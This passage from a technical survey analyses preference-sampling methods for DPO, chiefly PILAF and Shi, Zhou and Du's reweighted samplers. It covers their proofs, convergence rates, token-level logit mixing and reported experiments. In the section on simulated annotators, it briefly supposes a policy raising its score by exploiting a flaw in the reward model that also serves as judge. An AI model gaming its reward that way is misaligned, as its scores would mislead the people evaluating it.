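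The second reason is that the prompt weight also scales the label noise, and the proof accounts for this by using the largest weight of any prompt. Drawing prompts in proportion to $w(x)$, instead of weighting the loss, would avoid this penalty.

Together, the two effects make $C_1$ equal to $C$ times the largest value of $1+Z^+Z^-$ over all prompts. The paper's appendix shows that $C_1$ therefore depends on the problem, although the main text calls it a universal constant. The factor $1+Z^+Z^-$ is 2.9 for the three responses above and about 15 for two equally likely responses whose implicit rewards differ by 4.

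The proof also replaces the current policy $\pi_\theta$ with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ in the last line of the covariance calculation, without justification. The substitution is reasonable if the current policy is close to optimal. If it isn't, the labels match the curvature in the wrong region, since the current policy may rarely produce the responses that the optimal policy favours.

### The value gap

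Combining the curvature with the covariance bound gives the rest of Theorem 4.3. The matrix $\Sigma_*$ appears in the cost and its inverse in the bound on the error, so they cancel. For large $n$, the lost value $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$ is then at most $C_1/(2\beta n)$ times a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, where $d$ is the number of parameters. A chi-square variable is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables and has mean $d$. The value gap is thus of order $d/n$, so twice as many labels halve it. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that it exceeds a constant times $d(1+\varepsilon)/n$ is at most

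$$\exp\Big\{-\frac d2\big(\varepsilon-\log(1+\varepsilon)\big)\Big\}.$$

With 100 parameters, for instance, the probability of exceeding the typical level by half is under 1%.

The value gap shrinks at order $d/n$ under any sampler whose information matrix has an inverse, including ordinary sampling from the policy. T-PILAF changes only the constant. Because $\Sigma_*$ cancels, the bound no longer depends on whether $J$ is much more sensitive in some directions than in others. Feng and colleagues call this structure-invariant. The bound is invariant to the shape of $\Sigma_*$, but it still depends on the size of the reward gaps through $C_1$.

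The theorem holds for a fixed number of parameters as the number of labels goes to infinity, and language models are far from that regime. Feng and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a dataset with 161,000 prompts. At one comparison per prompt, $d/n$ is about 50,000, so the bound is not useful if we take $d$ literally. The theorem also requires $\Sigma_*$ to be invertible, which it isn't for a language model because some directions carry zero information. Removing those directions, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* does in its analysis, would leave a smaller effective $d$, perhaps much smaller, but the PILAF theorems don't give its size.

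### In what sense the sampler is optimal

PILAF calls its sampling optimal in its title, and its abstract claims optimality from both an optimisation and a statistical perspective. The optimisation claim is that, to first order, the expected step follows the steepest direction of $J$. That direction is the best one for a very small step, but it depends on how the network is parameterised and isn't necessarily the quickest route to the optimum over many steps.

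The statistical claim is that the information matrix has the same shape as the curvature of $J$. Feng and colleagues call the resulting estimates asymptotically efficient. In statistics, that term usually means that an estimator extracts as much as possible from a given kind of data, not that the data were the best one could have collected. Maximum likelihood is efficient in this sense under any sampler. The paper gives an upper bound on T-PILAF's error but no lower bound for other samplers, so the theorems don't rule out that another sampler would reach a smaller value gap with the same number of labels.

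Han and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe PILAF as aligning the gradient of the preference loss with that of the true objective, and contrast it with their own method, which chooses pairs by an explicit information criterion. Calling a sampler optimal in that stricter sense would require stating which function of the information matrix it should minimise and showing that no other distribution of comparisons achieves a lower value.

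## How reweighted sampling changes the speed of convergence

Besides changing the direction of each step, the inverse-variance weight affects how many steps training needs. Shi, Zhou and Du prove this for DPO on a finite set of responses. They treat training as plain gradient descent and study how quickly the policy's implicit reward gaps approach the true ones. They first assume that every step uses the exact gradient, as if annotators had supplied infinitely many labels, so this part of the analysis covers optimisation speed and not how many labels are needed.

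### Three samplers

Take one prompt with $A$ possible responses. The policy is *tabular*, which means that each response $y$ has its own parameter $\theta_y$ and $\pi_\theta(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training starts at the reference policy. The quantity to shrink is the *gap error*

$$\delta(y,y')=\Delta-\Delta_\theta,$$

which is zero for every pair exactly when the policy is optimal.

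The *uniform sampler* draws both responses uniformly from the whole set. The *reward-guided sampler* adds to these uniform pairs others in which one response comes from a distribution proportional to $e^{r^*}$ and the other from one proportional to $e^{-r^*}$, in a ratio that gives each pair a total weight of $1/s'(\Delta)$. The *policy-guided sampler* does the same with the implicit reward in place of $r^*$, so the weight is $1/s'(\Delta_\theta)$.

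Shi, Zhou and Du multiply each gradient by a coefficient so that they can compare the samplers at a common step size. The uniform sampler then gives every pair the weight 4, which is $1/s'(0)$, as if every pair were tied. The policy-guided sampler takes the same first step, since all implicit gaps start at zero.

### Removing the linear error

For the policy-guided sampler, the proof carries the Taylor expansion from the previous section one term further:

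$$\frac{s(\Delta)-s(\Delta_\theta)}{s'(\Delta_\theta)}=\delta+\frac{s''(\xi)}{2\,s'(\Delta_\theta)}\,\delta^2,$$

where $\xi$ lies between the two gaps. A gradient step of size $\eta$ raises the implicit reward of $y$ by $\eta\beta^2$ times the sum of this expression over all rivals $y'$. Subtracting the same update for another response gives the new gap error:

$$\delta_{\text{new}}(y,y')=(1-\eta\beta^2A)\,\delta(y,y')+\text{terms in }\delta^2.$$

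With $\eta=1/(\beta^2A)$ the first term vanishes, and only squared errors remain. This is the same as a step of Newton's method on the reweighted loss, with the weights held fixed. The weights make the loss equally curved in every relevant direction, so a single number can replace the inverse curvature matrix that Newton's method normally requires. At half this step size, half of the linear error remains after each step, so convergence is linear instead of quadratic.

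The rest of the proof bounds the squared terms. The second derivative of the sigmoid never exceeds 0.097 in size. Under the reward-guided sampler the slope in the denominator is at least $s'(1)\approx0.197$, so the largest error after a step is at most half the square of the largest error before it. Starting from an error of at most 1, the bounds run 0.5, 0.125, 0.0078, and so on. Under the policy-guided sampler, implicit gaps can overshoot the true range, to at most 1.388, where the slope is 0.159. This changes the factor from 0.5 to 0.611. For the uniform sampler there is no such cancellation, and each step multiplies the bound by 0.588. After $T$ steps the guarantees are as follows:

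| Sampler | Bound on the largest gap error | At $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $0.588^{T}$ | 0.12 |
| Reward-guided | $0.5^{\,2^T-1}$ | 0.00003 |
| Policy-guided | $0.611^{\,2^T-1}$ | 0.0006 |

Convergence is *linear* when each step multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor. It is *quadratic* when each step roughly squares the error, which about doubles the number of correct digits.

### Why uniform sampling stays linear

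Comparing upper bounds can't show that one method is slower, because its bound may be loose. Shi, Zhou and Du therefore also prove a lower bound for uniform sampling. Their example has three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1. The sigmoid's slopes at the three reward gaps are 0.243, 0.224 and 0.197. Near the optimum, each step multiplies the errors by a fixed matrix built from these slopes. Removing all the errors in one step would require this matrix to be zero, which no step size can achieve because the slopes differ.

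The matrix has two modes that shrink independently. At the theorem's step size, $1/(3\beta^2)$, one step leaves 17% of the first mode and 6% of the second. A step size of about $0.401/\beta^2$ would remove the first mode entirely, and one of about $0.355/\beta^2$ would remove the second, but each would leave more than a tenth of the other mode. The published proof assumes that no step size removes either mode entirely, which is false at these two values. The flaw is minor, since a typical starting error contains both modes and still shrinks linearly.

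One can also run the three updates on this example from the reference policy. The largest gap error then develops like this:

| Step | Uniform | Reward-guided | Policy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.14 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0034 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $7\times10^{-8}$ |
| 4 | 0.0003 | $8\times10^{-13}$ | $8\times10^{-16}$ |

The samplers do differ in convergence speed, but uniform sampling converges much faster than its bound guarantees, and an error of 0.0003 is already far below anything an annotator could detect. With the best fixed step size, uniform sampling would shrink the slower mode about sixteenfold per step. The policy-guided sampler also beats the reward-guided one here, although its bound is worse. The reward-guided sampler overshoots on the first step because its weights use the slope at the true gap, and that slope is too small for a policy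 that starts at a gap of zero.

### Larger rewards

Uniform sampling does well in this example because the rewards lie in $[0,1]$, so the weights vary little. Label variance ranges only from 0.197 to 0.25, and the largest weight is 27% larger than the smallest. If reward gaps reached 4, the largest weight would be 14 times the smallest.

Suppose a prompt has two responses with a true gap of 4. After five steps, the gap error is 1.0 under uniform sampling and 0.002 under policy-guided sampling. A larger step would help uniform sampling but could make training unstable on prompts whose responses are nearly tied. The reward-guided sampler does worst. Its first step raises the implicit gap to 27, and it takes more than twenty further steps to recover. So the practical benefit of reweighting may be largest outside the narrow range that the theorem covers. The argument for the reward-guided sampler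 no longer holds once rewards span more than about 1.5.

The simulations of Shi, Zhou and Du also go beyond that range. They used 20 responses with rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the rewards typically span almost 4. Both mixtures converged much faster than uniform sampling, until floating-point precision stopped further progress. When the simulations used only one component of a mixture, the tilted pairs mattered more than the uniform ones, but tilted pairs alone gave no stable advantage.

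### Noisy gradients

With finitely many labels, every step has sampling noise. Shi, Zhou and Du model this noise as an unbiased error with scale $\sigma$. At their step size, $\sigma$ is roughly the noise that one step adds to the implicit reward of a response. If $\sigma$ is below 1/576, the root-mean-square gap error under the reward-guided sampler falls to at most $14\sigma$ in about $\log_2(1/\sigma)$ steps. The theorem omits the logarithm's base, but the last line of the proof works only with base 2. For $\sigma=0.001$, the error is at most 0.014 after nine steps.

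The proof bounds the error after $t$ steps by $12\sigma+2^{-t}$, so it guarantees linear convergence, with the $2^{-t}$ term halving at each step. This is hardly faster than uniform sampling without noise, which multiplies the error by 0.588 at each step. The constant 14 is probably pessimistic, since each step removes most of the old error and adds new noise of order $\sigma$.

The condition on $\sigma$ is hard to meet. With three responses of similar quality and labels spread evenly over the three pairs, getting the noise below 1/576 takes nearly 900,000 labels per step. The theorem does not cover real training, which uses far noisier steps and keeps the step size small to average over many of them.

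The policy-guided sampler needs the rejection step described in the previous section because noise can push an implicit gap well past any true gap. The sampler discards 59% of tilted pairs with an implicit gap of 2 and 94% of those with a gap of 4. Because no true gap exceeds 1, capping the implicit gap at 1 always gives a value between the implicit gap and the true one, so the same $14\sigma$ guarantee holds. However, applying the cap requires knowing the range of the rewards.

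Shi, Zhou and Du prove no upper or lower bound for uniform sampling with noise, and they leave the lower bound as an open problem. Their intuition is that noise could make training unstable by pushing the implicit gaps into the flat part of the sigmoid, where their convergence argument fails. The separation between the samplers persists under noise in the simulations, but they do not prove it.

The noise model also excludes systematic errors in the labels. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 while the policy's implicit reward preferred the correct one by 5.5. The apparent gap error is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and all of it comes from the faulty label. A method that converges quickly to the annotator's rewards would also converge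 quickly to this mistake. Huang and colleagues instead select pairs by the difference between the absolute gaps, which for this pair is 0.7, below the average.

### From uniform draws to existing methods

Almost all responses drawn uniformly from everything a language model could write would be gibberish. Shi, Zhou and Du show that the loss in policy value is at most the average gap error when one response comes from the optimal policy and the other from the current one. Errors on responses that neither policy produces don't add to this bound. To connect the theory to practice, they therefore replace the uniform distribution with one concentrated on plausible responses, which they call a posterior, and classify existing methods by how their sampling differs from it.

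Original DPO, which draws both responses from the reference policy, and on-policy DPO count as uniform sampling in this scheme because neither favours pairs with large gaps. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues proposed two iterative methods that do. One draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, which matches the tilted part of the policy-guided sampler. The second method pairs the best and worst of several responses according to a reward model, which roughly matches the tilted part of the reward-guided sampler. Both methods omit the ordinary pairs. Shi, Zhou and Du attribute this omission to treating every label as certain. This assumes infinitely large reward gaps, in which case the correct share of ordinary pairs tends to zero.

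The classification shows what the methods have in common, but convergence rates don't carry over from one method to another. If the underlying draws follow a distribution $q$ instead of the uniform one, the correction to each response is proportional to $q(y)$, so no single step size can correct every response fully in one step. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a step that fully corrects the common response makes only an eighth of the required correction to each rare one. Convergence is then linear even with the inverse-variance weight. The same applies to T-PILAF in the tabular setting, since its draws come from the current policy. The slower convergence may matter little in practice, because errors on rare responses have less effect on the policy's value.

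The practical sampler departs further from the theorem. It combines ordinary pairs from $\pi_\theta$ with pairs from distributions proportional to $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$ and $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$. These exponents don't depend on $\beta$ because the choice of posterior and sampling temperature cancels it. PILAF shifts the exponents by $\beta$ instead of one half, so at $\beta=0.1$ this sampler's tilt is five times as strong as PILAF's.

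### Beyond the tabular policy

A tabular policy has a separate parameter for each response, but a network shares parameters across responses, which changes the curvature of the loss. Han and colleagues treat the tabular policy as a special case of a log-linear policy, in which a response's score is a linear combination of fixed features. In a log-linear policy, the gradient differences $g$ are constant and the loss is convex, whereas in a general network $g$ changes during training and the loss need not be convex. Even in the log-linear case, the weight cancels $s'$ from the curvature but leaves the average of $g\,g^\top$, so a single step size can't remove the linear error in every direction unless the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled.

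Shi, Zhou and Du propose log-linear policies as the next case to study. They point out that a small set of responses would be enough to learn the optimal policy if their features span the feature space, so the method would not have to visit every response. This observation doesn't establish a convergence rate.

Rates can look quite different in other models. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyses a policy whose responses are numbers normally distributed around a linear prediction. Each round finds the optimal policy exactly and makes it the new reference. The remaining error after $t$ rounds is a fraction $\beta/(\beta+2t\sigma_0^2)$ of the original, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the initial variance of the responses. This falls only in proportion to $1/t$, because each round narrows the policy, and a narrower reference makes the next policy change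 less. Each round is a complete optimisation, so this rate isn't directly comparable with a rate per gradient step. Kim and colleagues count labels instead of steps, which is more relevant when annotation is the main cost.

In the tabular model, every sampler that covers all the pairs leads to the same optimal policy, so the choice of sampler affects only the speed of convergence. With a restricted policy class, the sampler can also affect which policy is reached, and fast convergence is of little use unless that policy is good. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a log-linear example with one parameter confined between $-4$ and 4. Offline DPO settles between 0 and 2, while online DPO with ordinary on-policy pairs reaches 4 and produces a policy with a higher value.

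## Reweighted sampling on real language models

The tilted policies $\pi_\theta^+$ and $\pi_\theta^-$ assign probabilities to whole responses, but a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampler for a real model therefore has to adjust the logits.

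### A tilt for each token

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text so far. Raising the product to a power is the same as raising every factor to that power, and in logarithms a power becomes a coefficient. Feng and colleagues therefore approximate the two tilted policies by mixing logits:

$$\pi_\theta^{+}:\ \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\beta)\,h_\theta-\beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \pi_\theta^{-}:\ \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\beta)\,h_\theta+\beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

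Here $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the logits of the current policy and the reference policy after the same text. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the first has probability 60% under the current policy and 30% under the reference policy. With $\beta=0.1$, the upward rule raises the 60% to 63%, and the downward rule lowers it to 57%. This small change recurs at every token where the two models' probabilities differ, and a response can have hundreds of tokens.

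The practical algorithm, PILAF, then goes like this:

1. Draw a prompt and toss a fair coin.
2. On heads, generate both responses from $\pi_\theta$. On tails, generate one response with the upward rule and the other with the downward rule.
3. Ask the annotator which response is better.
4. After a batch of such comparisons, update the policy with the ordinary DPO loss.

The $\beta$ of the objective determines the mixing coefficients, so there is nothing new to tune. In both rules the coefficients add up to 1, so mixing changes nothing when the policy and the reference policy are the same. They are the same in the first round, so that round is ordinary sampling and can't save any labels, as with T-PILAF.

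Feng and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, where one pass is one model processing one response. An ordinary pair takes two passes. A tilted pair takes four because both models have to process each response. If a fair coin decides which kind of pair to sample, the average is three passes, 50% more than ordinary sampling for the same number of labels. The extra pass is very cheap compared with a human label, but it matters more when a model does the labelling.

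### Normalising at every token

The token rule is not an exact way to sample from the tilted policies. Softmax makes the probabilities sum to one at each token, whereas the definition of $\pi_\theta^+$ normalises once, over all complete responses. To sample from $\pi_\theta^+$ exactly, the probability of the next token $y_t$ would have to be proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\beta} V(x,y_{\le t}),$$

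where $V$ is the average of $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta$ over all the ways in which the policy might continue the text. The token rule leaves $V$ out. Feng and colleagues justify this by assuming that the link between reward and policy holds for every truncated response as well as for complete ones. Without $V$, the rule takes no account of where a token leads.

This can matter a lot. Suppose a response can open in style A or style B, and the policy and the reference policy each choose either style half the time. After A, they agree on everything. After B come 100 tokens with two options each. The reference policy gives each option 50%, while the policy gives one 90% and the other 10%. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact $\pi_\theta^+$ opens with B 98% of the time and the exact $\pi_\theta^-$ only 3% of the time. A tilted pair would almost always compare a B response with an A response,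 and so test the policy's large implicit preference for B. Under the token rule, both sampling policies still open with B half the time, because the policy and the reference policy agree about the first token. Pairs then compare the two styles no more often than under ordinary sampling. The KL divergence in this example is 18, which is within the range that Feng and colleagues measured in training, though the example is deliberately extreme in putting all the disagreement after one opening.

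Shi, Zhou and Du also mix logits. They justify this by showing that the most probable response under the tilted policy is the one with the largest sum of mixed logits. This is correct, but it concerns only the most probable response. It doesn't establish that random sampling from the mixed logits produces responses with the right frequencies, and they sampled at random in their experiments.

One could get closer to the exact distribution by generating several ordinary responses and choosing one with probability proportional to $e^{r_\theta}$ or $e^{-r_\theta}$, but this needs more generations per pair. Best-of-$N$ sampling, one of the baselines below, is a cruder version that always takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

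The decoding settings in the iterative experiments also kept both the ordinary and the tilted responses from following the distributions in the theorems. Feng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely by multiplying all logits by 1.43, a larger change than the 10% tilt. They also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. Both settings are common.

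### The fair coin

Because $Z^+Z^-$ is at least 1, T-PILAF draws from the tilted policies at least half the time. PILAF's fair coin therefore produces tilted pairs too rarely, except when all implicit rewards for a prompt are equal. Feng and colleagues argue that the factor $e^{r_\theta}$ stays close to 1 for small $\beta$, but with $\beta=0.1$ it is about 12 at the average implicit reward of the final policy in their iterative test. That average is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence of 25, which gives 2.5.

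A high average implicit reward does no harm by itself, because it raises $Z^+$ and lowers $Z^-$ by the same factor. The harm depends on how much the implicit rewards for one prompt vary. If they follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, the product $Z^+Z^-$ is $e^v$, and the exact share of tilted draws is $e^v/(1+e^v)$. The table gives this share and how strongly a fair coin emphasizes lopsided pairs, assuming exact sampling from the tilted policies. Under the inverse-variance weight, a pair's frequency relative to ordinary sampling should be 14 times as high for an implicit reward gap of 4 as for a tie.

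| Standard deviation of implicit reward | Exact share of tilted draws | Emphasis on gap 4 with a fair coin (exact: 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 62% | 11 |
| 1 | 73% | 8 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.5 |

In the last row, the tilted half of the draws goes mostly to pairs with gaps around 8, which leaves too few draws for pairs with gaps of 4.

If the implicit rewards are normally distributed, their variance is also $2\beta^2$ times the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 25 at $\beta=0.1$ then gives a standard deviation of 0.7, so the fair-coin approximation may have been tolerable in these experiments. But the rewards don't have to be normally distributed. In the example with styles A and B, the exact share is 93% even though the KL divergence is lower.

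Shi, Song and colleagues keep the exact odds in their definition of the sampler, as the average of $e^{r_\theta(y)-r_\theta(y')}$ over pairs from the current policy. Estimating that average from ordinary responses would be noisy, because a few pairs with very large gaps in $r_\theta$ would dominate it. Using the exact share also takes more compute, about 3.5 forward passes per pair when 73% of draws are tilted.

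### PILAF's experiments

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's preferred responses to get the reference policy. To label the pairs, they used a Skywork reward model, also built on Llama-3.1-8B, and treated its scores as the true rewards in a Bradley-Terry model. They then used the same reward model to score the trained policies on 8,550 test prompts.

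They compared PILAF with ordinary sampling and two other samplers. *Best-of-$N$* sampling generates eight responses and sends the two with the highest and lowest implicit reward to the annotator. The original version has the annotator score all eight, but they allowed each method only one label per pair. *Hybrid* sampling draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It also uses a modified loss that encourages exploration, so its results do not isolate the effect of the sampler.

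They ran an iterative test and a fully online one. In the iterative test, each method started from the same policy, which had already gone through one round of ordinary sampling.

| Sampler | Iterative: reward | KL | $J$ | Online: reward | KL | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
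| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF has the highest reward and the highest $J$ in both settings. (The online value of $J$ for hybrid sampling seems to be a mistake, since its reward and KL divergence imply −8.07, but hybrid sampling comes last either way.) The paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

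Most of PILAF's advantage over ordinary sampling comes from a smaller KL penalty. In the iterative test, its $J$ is 1.38 higher, of which 0.36 comes from higher reward and 1.02 from the smaller penalty. In the online test, its $J$ is 0.69 higher, and only 0.08 of that comes from reward. If two responses differ in reward by 0.08, the annotator prefers the better one 52% of the time. So online PILAF reached about the same reward as ordinary sampling while staying much closer to the reference policy.

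The theory suggests that these results arise because ordinary DPO is quick to widen a reward gap and slow to narrow one that has grown too wide. Overly wide gaps mean a needlessly large KL divergence. For example, if the true gap is 2 and the policy's gap is 0, the error enters the ordinary DPO gradient as 0.38. If the policy's gap is 4, the error enters as only 0.10, because both 2 and 4 lie in the flat part of the sigmoid. The inverse-variance weight strengthens the correction of wide gaps. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

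In the online test, PILAF and best-of-8 followed similar curves of reward against KL divergence, but PILAF was further along after the same number of steps. It used three forward passes per pair, compared with eight for best-of-8.

The timing of labelling made a bigger difference than the sampler. Ordinary sampling in the online test ended with a $J$ more than 5 higher than PILAF's in the iterative test. The two tests also used different temperatures, so timing may not explain all of that difference, but the result is consistent with the large gains that Lanchantin and colleagues found from refreshing responses during training.

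### The claimed savings

The introduction to the PILAF paper reports that PILAF cuts annotation and computing costs by over 40% in the iterative setting. This figure is based on PILAF reaching the baselines' final reward about halfway through training, which the results section describes as around 40% less training time.

Less training time does not necessarily mean fewer labels. In the iterative setting, the annotator labels all the pairs before training begins, and training then goes through them twice. Stopping halfway saves gradient steps but no labels, because the policy has already seen every label once. To show that PILAF needs fewer labels, the paper would have to report a run that reaches the same result with a smaller labelled set, and it doesn't. The saving in compute is also smaller than the saving in training time, because PILAF's responses take more compute to generate.

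In the online setting, fewer steps mean fewer labels, because every step requires labelling. Feng and colleagues also describe a lower labelling cost there but give no percentage. Even a 40% saving in the second round would be only 20% over two rounds of equal size, since the first round is the same for both methods.

### Starting from an overfitted policy

In a harder test, Feng and colleagues started online training from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. Ordinary sampling ended with a reward of −3.95, a KL divergence of 39.85 and a $J$ of −7.93. PILAF ended with a reward of −3.54, a KL divergence of 26.45 and a $J$ of −6.19. Best-of-8 and hybrid sampling had $J$ values between these, at −7.28 and −7.82.

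PILAF's lead over ordinary sampling is larger in this test, which starts from an overfitted policy, than in the other two. Feng and colleagues suggest that the interpolation lets the policy escape a poor region where ordinary sampling remains. An overfitted policy also tends to have implicit gaps that are too wide, and the inverse-variance weight should help most with those. The KL divergence under PILAF fluctuated early in training, which might happen if the weight overcorrects a policy that is confident and wrong. PILAF ended with a slightly higher $J$ from the overfitted start than from the normal one, so the overfitted start may not have been especially bad.

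### Shi, Zhou and Du's experiments

Shi, Zhou and Du tested the stronger tilt described in the previous section. For the token that the policy gives 60% and the reference policy gives 30%, this tilt produces probabilities of 74% and 44%, compared with 63% and 57% under PILAF. The derivation starts from the inverse-variance weight but then uses a sampling temperature of $2\beta$, which also magnifies the tilt. The exponential terms in the weight become $e^{\pm\Delta_\theta/(2\beta)}$ instead of $e^{\pm\Delta_\theta}$, so with $\beta=0.1$, an implicit gap of 1 contributes a factor of 148 instead of the theoretical 2.7.

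They ran two experiments, each with 10,000 training prompts and 2,000 test prompts. They trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-type model on Iterative-Prompt, a collection of general instructions. They used the same reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the results. They trained each method for three rounds, repeating the training with three random seeds from the second round on. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the final policy beat the reference policy, with ranges for the reported spread across seeds.

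| Method | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| On-policy DPO | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| Hybrid | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Shi, Zhou and Du's sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

The gains of 7.4% on Safe-RLHF and 5.4% on Iterative-Prompt that Shi, Zhou and Du report are percentage points over vanilla DPO, which draws both responses from the reference policy. Switching to on-policy sampling accounts for 5.0 and 4.5 of those points. The new sampler adds the other 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF, which is large relative to the spread, and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, which is well within it. After the second round, the new sampler was less than a point ahead of on-policy DPO on both datasets, and hybrid sampling scored highest on Iterative-Prompt, with 80.3% compared with 77.7% for the new sampler.

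The mixture in these experiments also departs from the theory. Shi, Zhou and Du calculate the share of tilted pairs from an assumed largest reward gap, which they set to 4 for Safe-RLHF and 1 for Iterative-Prompt. Their formula then gives shares of 96% for Safe-RLHF and 61% for Iterative-Prompt, but they used 70% and 100%. The shares they used would be much closer to the formula's if the datasets were swapped. Only the Safe-RLHF run tests a mixture, because the Iterative-Prompt run had no ordinary pairs. In their own simulations, tilted pairs alone gave no stable advantage.

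They also removed the noise from the labels. The reward model supplied a win probability for each pair instead of a single winner, and the loss weighted both possible outcomes by their probabilities. This is a sensible way to check a theory about exact gradients. However, a human annotator provides only one bit per comparison, and pairs in which one response is much more likely to win need many more comparisons for the same precision.

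Neither paper directly compares this sampler with PILAF, so it remains unclear whether the stronger tilt helps or hurts. Feng and colleagues left the sampler out because it has more hyperparameters to tune.

### Simulated annotators

Both sets of experiments used a reward model instead of human annotators, so some of the theory's assumptions hold by construction. In the PILAF tests, for example, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Real annotators might find tilted pairs easier to judge, since the responses should differ more, or they might make careless mistakes on pairs that look obvious. Such mistakes would be harmful because the sampler gives lopsided pairs extra influence.

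Using the same model as annotator and judge also lets a policy raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, even if people would like its answers less. Shi, Zhou and Du acknowledge that reward-model scores are not enough and say they lacked the resources to run public benchmarks. Reward-model flaws affect PILAF's results less than it might seem, because most of PILAF's advantage is a lower KL divergence, which one can measure without a judge. It is unclear whether people would notice any benefit from the lower divergence.

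The largest model in either paper has 8 billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues call for larger experiments with human labels. The sampler could behave differently on larger models. For instance, if their responses to a prompt are more uniform, the implicit rewards vary less and the tilt has less effect.

No independent replication of either set of results seems to have appeared by October 2026, although one could easily go unnoticed among another paper's baselines. Han and colleagues tested their method on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, but they select pairs for the first round of labelling, where PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling.

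*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) comes closer. It studies online DPO under a fixed labelling and training budget. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the study compares strategies for choosing which pairs to label. One language model labels the pairs and a separate one evaluates the trained policy, a safeguard that both earlier papers lack. The main conclusion is that active selection struggles to beat a random choice of pairs. The study doesn't change how responses are generated, so it doesn't refute logit mixing, but it is a reason to want repeated runs and a separate judge before attributing a gain of a point or two to the sampler.

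## Optimal experimental design for pairwise comparisons

The inverse-variance weight comes from trying to make a training step follow the gradient of $J$, while optimal experimental design starts from the precision of the estimate. A *design* is a probability distribution over the available measurements. In preference learning, a measurement is a label for one candidate pair, so every sampler $\mu$ is a design.

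Suppose there are finitely many candidate pairs and pair $i$ gets a share $\mu_i$ of the labels. The information matrix is then

$$M(\mu)=\sum_i \mu_i\,s'(\Delta_i)\,g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

The total number of labels $n$ multiplies the information but doesn't affect which shares $\mu_i$ are best. We can therefore find the best shares without fixing $n$, then round each $n\mu_i$ to a whole number.

### Three criteria

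A design is good if the inverse of $M$ is small, and there are several ways to measure the size of a matrix:

- *D-optimality* maximises $\log\det M(\mu)$. The parameter values that are compatible with the labels form roughly an ellipsoid, and a D-optimal design minimises its volume.
- *A-optimality* minimises $\mathrm{tr}\,M(\mu)^{-1}$, the sum of the variances of the individual parameter estimates. Weighting these errors by what they cost the policy gives the trace criterion.
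- *G-optimality* minimises $\max_i\, g_i^{\top}M(\mu)^{-1}g_i$, the variance of the estimated reward gap for whichever candidate pair has the least certain gap.

The earlier example with two features, correctness (true weight 2) and brevity (true weight 0), shows how the criteria differ. The correctness pair has a label variance of 0.105 and the brevity pair one of 0.25. With 1,000 labels, the best designs are these:

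| Criterion | Share of labels on the correctness pair | Standard error, correctness | Standard error, brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| A | 61% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| G | 70% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The D-optimal design splits the labels evenly even though the correctness labels are less informative. Doubling one variance and halving the other leaves the determinant unchanged, so D-optimality doesn't favour the less certain weight. The G-optimal design assigns more labels to the correctness pair so that both gaps are equally uncertain.

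Most methods for preference learning use D-optimality. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) justifies this choice by arguing that a reward estimate that is imprecise in any direction could rank responses wrongly. That argument seems to favour G-optimality at least as much, since the D-optimal design in the table has the largest single error. The practical advantages of D-optimality are that the best design is easy to compute and stays the same if the features are rescaled, for instance by measuring brevity in characters instead of words.

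### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

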